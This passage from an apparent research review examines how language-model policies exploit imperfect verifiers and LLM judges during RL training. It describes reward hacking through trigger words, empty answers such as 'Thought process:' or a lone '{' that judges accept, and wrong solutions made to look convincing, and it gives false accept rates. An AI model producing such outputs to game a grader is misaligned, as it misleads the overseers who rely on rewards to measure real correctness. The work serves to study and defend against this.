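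The results had the predicted signs. Rad and colleagues also predict that with any positive $J$ the policy eventually gets as good as it would with perfect rewards, which they sum up as "rate, not fate". The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction also assumes that there is no KL penalty keeping the policy near its starting point. With such a penalty, the final accuracy in their equations depends on $J$.

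The two rows with $J=0.3$ suggest that random false accepts harm training more than random false rejects. The term $\sigma(p)$ in Rad and colleagues' equation explains this better than the long-run convergence rates they connect it to. For a prompt that the policy solves 13 percent of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 with the false accepts and 0.19 with the false rejects, so learning starts out more than twice as fast with the false rejects. By the convergence rates, the run with only false accepts should have done better. The order may not hold everywhere, since *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment on school math problems in which random false rejects did more damage.

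### Where policies tolerate random noise

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. That leaves $J=0.2$. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50 percent of questions, where $J=0$, training failed.

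Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on short programming problems. They trained Qwen3 8B with unit tests as the reward and, with some probability, reversed the test results of all 16 answers to a prompt at once. Up to a noise rate of 20 percent, scores late in training stayed within one point of clean training, and at 30 percent they were two points lower. At 40 percent, the peak score fell by eight points. The true losses could be somewhat larger, because the study used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20 percent noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

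The algebra of whole-group flips is simple. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so if $A$ is the correct set of advantages and $p$ now stands for the flip rate, the expected set is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

which points the right way whenever $p$ is below one half. Plesner and colleagues then kept the noise rate at 10 percent and changed only which results flipped together. The scores are the best that each model reached.

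| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All answers to a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

$J$ is 0.8 in all four noisy conditions, but noise on individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, while noise on whole groups lowered them by at most 1.4. Hard prompts probably explain part of the gap, because a single false accept there can set the direction of an update. When all 16 answers fail every test, flipping their verdicts together leaves them tied, but flipping them separately produces at least one false accept in 81 percent of such groups ($1-0.9^{16}$). These false accepts push the model toward random wrong answers. The pushes cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues flipped whole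 questions because they thought that flipping single answers would hardly matter. Most of the noisy results come from only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some models are less robust to reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning.

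The 72.02 percent on MATH-500 is also weak evidence about noise in general. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model behind that result, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21.4 points on the test from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. $J$ is zero for random rewards, so the formula predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observes that training methods with noisy or random rewards that worked on Qwen2.5 did not work on Llama and OLMo. The programming results therefore deserve more weight.

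### What happens when the error has a trigger

Egashira and colleagues added one error at a time to a checker that was always right. The task was arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also kept the original checker, so they could track the policy's true success rate throughout. The table gives the percentage of new problems the policy solved on a single attempt.

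| Error in the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
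| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost about 3 points with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 21 or 85 points with one that accepted a single word, depending on the word.

With "Certainly", the policy began its answers with the word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Soon nearly every answer received a reward of 1, and because the scores were tied, the policy stopped improving. With "python", the policy wrote Python-like code, made up the output and gave that as its answer. Training rewarded this habit, and the policy lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

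The $J$ formula can't predict this collapse. The "python" checker never rejects a correct answer, so $J=1-\rho^+$ can't fall below zero, and the worst outcome the formula allows is stagnation. The formula can also be too pessimistic. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so $J$ was close to zero. Qwen still learned the task after switching to Chinese, though later than usual.

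A checker that makes fewer errors at the start can still train a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. It made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it were worse, especially OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed them steadily toward answers that were too high or too low.

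These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the experiments cover only one arithmetic task, with triggers the researchers chose by hand. Real judges also have triggers, including stock opening phrases, but few will be as simple as a single word that always works.

### Why some triggers ruin a policy

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

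$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would get from the exact checker. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse.

They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern.

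| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | $C(t)$ | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to a plateau, while a common phrase that correlated with bad answers led to collapse. In the "reason step by" run, the policy ended up repeating its own instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it faded out before the policy learned to exploit it. How often the policy writes a trigger is one of the two components of what this report calls exposure.

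The effect of an error tied to form also depends on what the policy tends to write. When Egashira and colleagues started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" error had no effect, because that model never wrote the word.

Lv and colleagues ran a similar but more extreme experiment. They rewarded the policy only for using phrases such as "First I need to", not for correct answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21 percent, presumably because those phrases accompanied careful reasoning. It later declined because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning and ran out of space before giving an answer.

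### A trigger that works half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the policy stopped exploiting it, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker.

Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the trigger's conditional advantage was too low. That needs another step, because the exact checker determines $C(t)$, which therefore doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. Let $a$ be the accuracy of answers with the trigger, $b$ the accuracy of answers without it, and $f$ the chance that the trigger gets a wrong answer accepted. Using the trigger then changes the average reward by

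$$(a-b)+f(1-a)$$

The first term reflects the conditional advantage, and the second is the extra reward from false accepts. If the trigger always works, $f=1$ and the sum is $1-b$, which is positive however bad the answers with the trigger are. For "python", $a$ is close to zero, so at $f=0.5$ the sum is about $0.5-b$, and the trigger increases reward only while the policy's other answers are right less than half the time.

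Early in training they were right about 20 percent of the time, so using the trigger raised their average reward at first. But a correct answer always received a reward of 1, while a "python" answer averaged only 0.5, so correct answers became common faster. Once accuracy passed 50 percent, using the trigger lowered the average reward. At $f=0.8$ the turning point is 80 percent accuracy, which is much harder to reach. That fits the Qwen run, which headed for collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below its usual level. This arithmetic ignores differences between questions, and nobody has tested it directly.

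### How exploitation feeds itself

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the process mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model against an automatic check of correctness. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that the judge accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while $q$ rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the reward rises by 10 percentage points but accuracy falls from 40 to 36 percent.

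Their main result says when $q$ grows. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the policy prefer wrongly accepted answers to correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$. Wrongly accepted answers therefore make training push harder toward producing more of them, although a sufficiently negative first term can stop their growth. This result assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer and that the training rule omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under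 GRPO-style training.

### Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger

Policies don't learn to exploit some systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings, the policy never learned to hit that range reliably, and the error only slowed training.

The unit tests for the programming problems that Plesner and colleagues used have natural errors, since they accept some faulty programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that false accepts did not grow over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each set of tests misses different bugs, so no single habit is rewarded across problems.

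Wrong reference answers do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. On those questions, the checker rejects the correct answer and rewards an error the policy already tends to make. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The mistakes vary from question to question, which may be why the policy didn't collapse as it did with "python".

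### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner and colleagues' title says that it is, while Zhu and Kang's title calls noisy data destructive. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a page from the sponsor of Zhu and Kang's study, the disputed claim comes from earlier work, which reported that training on entirely incorrect answers reduced performance by only 5 percent. Zhu and Kang found that such data can be less noisy than it looks, since 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers they collected from a model were correct.

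Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by distinguishing between types of error. Plesner and colleagues redraw their errors at random each time a prompt comes up, and they say they haven't shown robustness to persistent biases. Zhu and Kang's errors stay attached to particular questions and follow the model's own mistakes. This difference explains much of the disagreement, and the results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. At 10 percent noise, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points is consistent with Plesner and colleagues' data.

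The effect of random noise alone also varies widely, which the type of error can't explain. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The training set-up and the model clearly matter too. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so nobody knows yet how typical Qwen's tolerance of random noise is.

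Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of passing results, but the smaller judge's approvals were correct less often. They did only one training run per judge and did not establish what the policy was exploiting, if anything. However, an exploitable error would produce a rising reward with a falling true score, and random errors with a positive $J$ should not.

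## Can a judge that has the right answer in hand still be exploited?

Some judges that are given the correct answer still accept responses that contain no answer at all, and policies have learned to exploit this. These judges ought to be much harder to fool than ones that have to work out the correct answer themselves, since they only have to decide whether two answers match.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, despite a small KL penalty. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26 percent of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with only "Let's solve this problem step by step."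 The judge rated about 90 percent of the responses correct.

### Which empty answers judges accepted

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that open a solution without giving one, such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in four languages. They paired each string with about 18,000 questions from five test sets and counted how often each judge wrongly marked the string as matching the reference answer.

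| Judge | Average false accepts | Worst case | String and test set in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", mixed subjects |
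| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

MATH and AIME contain competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer NO to any unclear or incomplete solution, but this didn't work.

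Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.88, and it was right on 94.3 percent of VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. Such tests use real attempts at a solution, so they include almost none of the inputs on which these judges fail.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false accept rates and good agreement on normal responses, but false accept rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for reasoning before the verdict and taking a vote of five lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false accept rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges on negative examples, which brought their false accept rates close to zero.

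### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes ignore the response. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the reference answer. A judge that does this will output YES whenever it gets the right answer, whatever the policy wrote. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without a reference answer also often wrote their own solution, and compared the response with that. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of these judges' false rejects involved a mistake in their own solution.

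The best evidence for this explanation comes from removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge has nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false accept rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many fields, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. The judge can't have solved questions it never saw, so the remaining errors must have another cause.

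The differences between test sets only partly fit this explanation, so solving the problem is probably one cause among several. Judges that accept empty answers because they can solve the problem should accept fewer of them on hard problems. GPT-4o did, accepting an average of 21.5 percent on GSM8K and 3.6 percent on AIME. But Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 89.1 percent on AIME, though a model of its generation could solve only a small share of those problems. Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the researchers had noticed this habit, also accepted more on the harder set, with 4.7 percent on GSM8K and 28.2 percent on AIME.

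### Newer judges

Newer models have superseded all the judges in that audit. For *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin audited two open models released in 2026, using 14 kinds of empty answer and 471 math problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 percent of the problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2 percent, and a fake system notice on 0.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent, the word "True" on 0.4 percent, and none of the other strings.

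The prompt for both models left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string, but Qwen3.6 still accepted the bracket. Without the question, it can't have been solving the problem. The audit ran both models without their reasoning mode, so they might do better with it. Weaknesses can also be narrow, and a tester who tried only "Thought process:" would have concluded that Qwen3.6 was almost safe.

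### Rules compared with models

A developer with reference answers could avoid LLM judges and use a program to compare each answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers, which extract the final answer and use hand-written rules to decide whether it matches the reference. The answers these checkers accepted were almost always correct, but they also rejected many correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. On responses from a strong open model of early 2025, the Hugging Face checker accepted 95 percent of correct answers on MATH problems, 88 percent on a harder math set, and only 47 percent on general science questions.

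To recover correct answers that the rules rejected, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks only the rejected answers. When that model was an off-the-shelf one with 1.5 billion parameters, the trained policy averaged 57.3 percent on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for a policy trained with rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better judge. On the difficult cases that the rules reject, it now accepted 62 percent of correct answers, up from 49 percent, and its approvals were also right more often. Training against this judge went well for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply and stopped tracking the gold check, an independent measure of the true goal that the policy is never trained on. Here the check was GPT-4o, which graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The GPT-4o score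 fell steeply towards the end, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

The same thing happened on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on harder math problems and about 200 on general science. On a graduate-level science test, the best checkpoint from the science run scored 35.9 percent, below the model's 36.4 percent before training. Training with rules alone had raised the score to 41.4 percent.

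Using GPT-4o as the gold check is a weakness, because it accepted many empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' audit. Huang and colleagues validated it on 1,000 ordinary responses, where it agreed with two human annotators at a kappa of 0.93, but that test, like VerifyBench, doesn't show whether it rejects empty answers. If GPT-4o also accepted some of the policy's symbols, the true gap was larger than the measured one, so the conclusion still holds.

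One trained verifier, xVerify, resisted exploitation. It gives its verdict directly, without written reasoning. When its three-billion-parameter version was added to the hybrid, the reward and the gold check never differed by more than 0.004 in a run of about 550 steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an empty answer more text to influence, and that training on plain right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore style. The training probably matters more, because the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main audit also replied with a single word, and many of them performed very badly.

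In a separate test, the off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols 23.6 percent of the time, not far below the 29.5 percent for its fine-tuned version. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf one.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues offer a simple account of which weaknesses a policy finds. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. They call the product of the two rates exposure, and usually express it as an expected count per training step:

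$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the policy's propensity (the share of its responses that consist of the pattern), and FPR is the judge's false accept rate for that pattern.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, and 4 percent of them are a lone "{". That is about 10.2 responses. If the judge accepts "{" 63 percent of the time, as the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' study did in Lyu and colleagues' audit, training rewards

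$$256\times0.04\times0.63\approx6.5$$

of these empty answers at every step. The off-the-shelf version accepted "{" only 13 percent of the time in the same audit, which gives an exposure of 1.3. A pattern that a judge accepts 85 percent of the time, but that the policy writes in only 0.3 percent of its responses, has an exposure of about 0.65. A list of what the judge accepts would put this last pattern at the top, although it is the least likely of the three to be reinforced.

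In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. They also fitted a formula for the step $t$ at which exploitation begins, $\ln t=5.64-1.03\ln x$, where $x$ is the exposure. For $x=6.5$, it gives a step of about 41. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before exploitation begins, as one would expect if exploitation starts once a pattern has been rewarded a certain number of times.

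### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues could not test this on an ordinary policy, because theirs almost never wrote such patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model belonged to any of the 14 kinds. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, the total exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns:

1. They took 2,000 correct answers written by the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and replaced some of them with empty answers. Then they fine-tuned the policy on the mixture.
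2. They split the 14 patterns into three groups and planted each pattern from one group in 0.3 percent of the examples, from another in 1.2 percent, and from the remaining group in 4.0 percent. They made three starting policies and rotated the doses, so that every pattern had every dose once.
3. They measured how often each judge accepted each pattern and how often each starting policy wrote it, and recorded the exposures before training.
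4. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 responses, with the judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. A hidden rule-based checker served as the gold check.
5. Every ten steps they collected 200 answers. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

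The rotation separates the two parts of exposure, which are how often the judge accepts a pattern and the policy's propensity to produce it. A judge accepts "{" equally often regardless of the starting policy, so if the policies exploit different patterns, the difference must come from their propensities.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones, and the other three judges each had three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls, using policies with nothing planted. Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false accept rate in 6, and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither the highest false accept rate nor the highest propensity.

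One of the judges was Qwen3.6, the 2026 model that accepts a lone bracket. Policies exploited it in two of its three runs, but not in the one with the lowest dose of "{".

The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more starting policies, each with just two planted patterns, and chose the pairs so that one factor alone would point to the wrong pattern. The table shows one run from each of the three settings.

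| Judge | Pattern | Written | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
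| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the predicted window each time, though always earlier than the formula's central estimate. This is the study's most convincing result, because the researchers had committed to the predictions before training and each run started from a different policy.

### The more accurate judge was easier to exploit

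Lyu and colleagues tested both judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. On 1,000 of the policy's ordinary responses, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the off-the-shelf model was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf model in only one.

Exposure accounts for the difference. Both judges were used with the same starting policies, but the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 13 and 37 percent for the less accurate judge. The less accurate judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 in only one run, the one where the policy exploited it. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at comparing real answers but worse at rejecting empty ones, and the accuracy test contained almost only real answers.

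Across these judges, accuracy on ordinary responses was a poor predictor of how exploitable a judge was. The small version of xVerify and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally accurate, yet policies exploited only Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never did so on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, even at exposures as high as 9.4. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

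GRPO's arithmetic explains most of this. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted response has the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The factor 7/8 comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation than the earlier examples used.) Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 21 percent of responses to hard problems and 64 percent of responses to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted response, empty or not, was therefore about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones.

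Like the "python" trigger that worked only half the time, a pattern also has to earn more than the policy's average response. Its average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 63 percent of the time, this quantity is about +1.03 on the hard problems and −0.02 on the easy ones. Exploiting the same weakness in the same judge therefore brings a large gain on the hard problems and almost none on the easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

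The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Avoiding hard problems would also limit training, since a policy has little left to learn from problems it already solves.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) reached nearly the same condition in *Wrong the Same Way*, with a very different experiment. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems, and in others it differed for each. The checker's false accept rate, counted over possible answers, was the same in all runs.

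Before training, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong on average. This fell to 2.5 percent when every problem had its own wrong answer, but ended at 16.0 percent when all problems shared one. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, each problem where an answer is accepted makes the model more likely to give that answer everywhere, and each problem where it is rejected makes the model less likely to. In the simplest version of the theory, a shared wrong answer spreads if the share of problems where it is accepted (FPR) exceeds the policy's overall pass rate ($q$).

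The increase to 16.0 percent is not statistically clear, because one of the ten runs accounts for much of it. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The theory helps explain why it is so dangerous for a judge to accept a lone "{". The string is the same for every problem, so all the false accepts reinforce one habit.

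### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but the policy can later switch to another. In the Qwen2.5-7B run in the table above, "{" took off at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By the end of training, "Thought process:" had replaced "{", even though its initial exposure was only 1.46.

At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses. It accepted both patterns much more often than that, and "{" was rewarded more often because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69 percent. The rate for "Thought process:", at 86 percent, was still above that average, so training began to favour it over "{". Lyu and colleagues saw later exploitation of this kind in six runs, and in every one the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. In another run, the pattern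 with the higher acceptance rate had already vanished from the policy's responses, and the first pattern remained dominant.

False accept rates therefore become more informative the longer training goes on. A long run may well end with the pattern that the judge accepts most often, if the policy still writes it. Blocking individual patterns delayed exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had first exploited, the policy exploited a different one 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

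### Would this happen without planted patterns?

This did not happen in Lyu and colleagues' three control runs. Their study used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, and tracked only 14 known patterns. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were empty answers. The results are good evidence about which weakness comes to dominate when a policy already writes several such patterns, but they can't show how often an ordinary policy would start writing one.

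Nothing was planted in the collapses that Zhao and Huang and their colleagues reported, so ordinary policies can find these weaknesses by themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite another case, *AdvJudge-Zero* by Li, Wu and Liu, in which 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Scale may explain part of the difference. By step 450, Huang and colleagues had sampled about 3.7 million responses (8,192 per step), 48 times as many as the 76,800 in a whole run by Lyu and colleagues, so a rare pattern had far more chances to appear. But Zhao and colleagues' run used only about 120,000 responses, so large numbers aren't always necessary. Their policy had no instruction training, and their judge accepted "Thought process:" on 67 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the test set. Applying exposure in practice would require measuring natural propensities across different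 policies, which nobody has done. The threshold of 1.92 also comes from runs with 256 responses per step, where it is 0.75 percent of the responses, and it may not apply to other set-ups.

### A test made before training ages

A judge's error rate is an average over the texts it judges, and training the policy changes those texts. In the extreme case of the collapsed runs, Qwen2.5-72B misjudged about 90 percent of what Zhao and colleagues' policy wrote, though it judged about 94 percent of ordinary benchmark responses correctly.

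A judge's accuracy can also decline without any tricks, because a better policy makes more convincing mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

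This comparison is between different models, not stages of one policy's training, and the judges had no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that judges with a reference decline in the same way. The decline should be milder there, because a judge that can compare final answers doesn't need to find the mistake in the reasoning. Rule-based checkers have the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that they rejected more of them as the models writing the answers became stronger, partly because strong models solve problems whose answers can be written in many ways.

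Two studies followed a judge during training, and their results suggest different answers. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines models that create images and score their own work. As the policy moved away from its starting point, a frozen judge's scores agreed less and less with an outside panel's. The judge was then updated five times on its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

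*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such decline. It compared a judge's rewards with the true correctness of all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge never overrated the responses on average. That is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the reward also tracked the gold check closely for the first 200 to 450 steps, so stopping at step 100 would have revealed no problem with their judge.

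Repeating the audit during training takes relatively few extra responses. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses to measure a policy's propensities on one set of problems, about 5 percent of the number a single run produces. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

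## What happens when the judge has no right answer to compare with?

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out for itself whether a response is right. If it doesn't, it can only go by how right the response looks, and a policy can learn to write responses that look better without being better. This is harder to notice than a collapse into empty answers, such as replying "Thought process:" to every question, which anyone would spot after reading a few outputs. A wrong solution that reads like a correct one is easy to miss, and there is no answer key to show that reward no longer tracks accuracy.

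Researchers can still measure the gap in two ways. They can choose a task that has an answer key and hide the key from the judge, or they can use a stronger judge in place of the key. The second method works for essays and medical advice as well as math, but a policy may be able to fool the stronger judge too.

### Wrong answers that look right

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, hid the answer key to GSM8K, the set of school math problems. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it judged its own answers. One round of training goes like this:

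1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, now acting as the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. The training program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

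The gold check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, is a program that compares the policy's final answer with the key.

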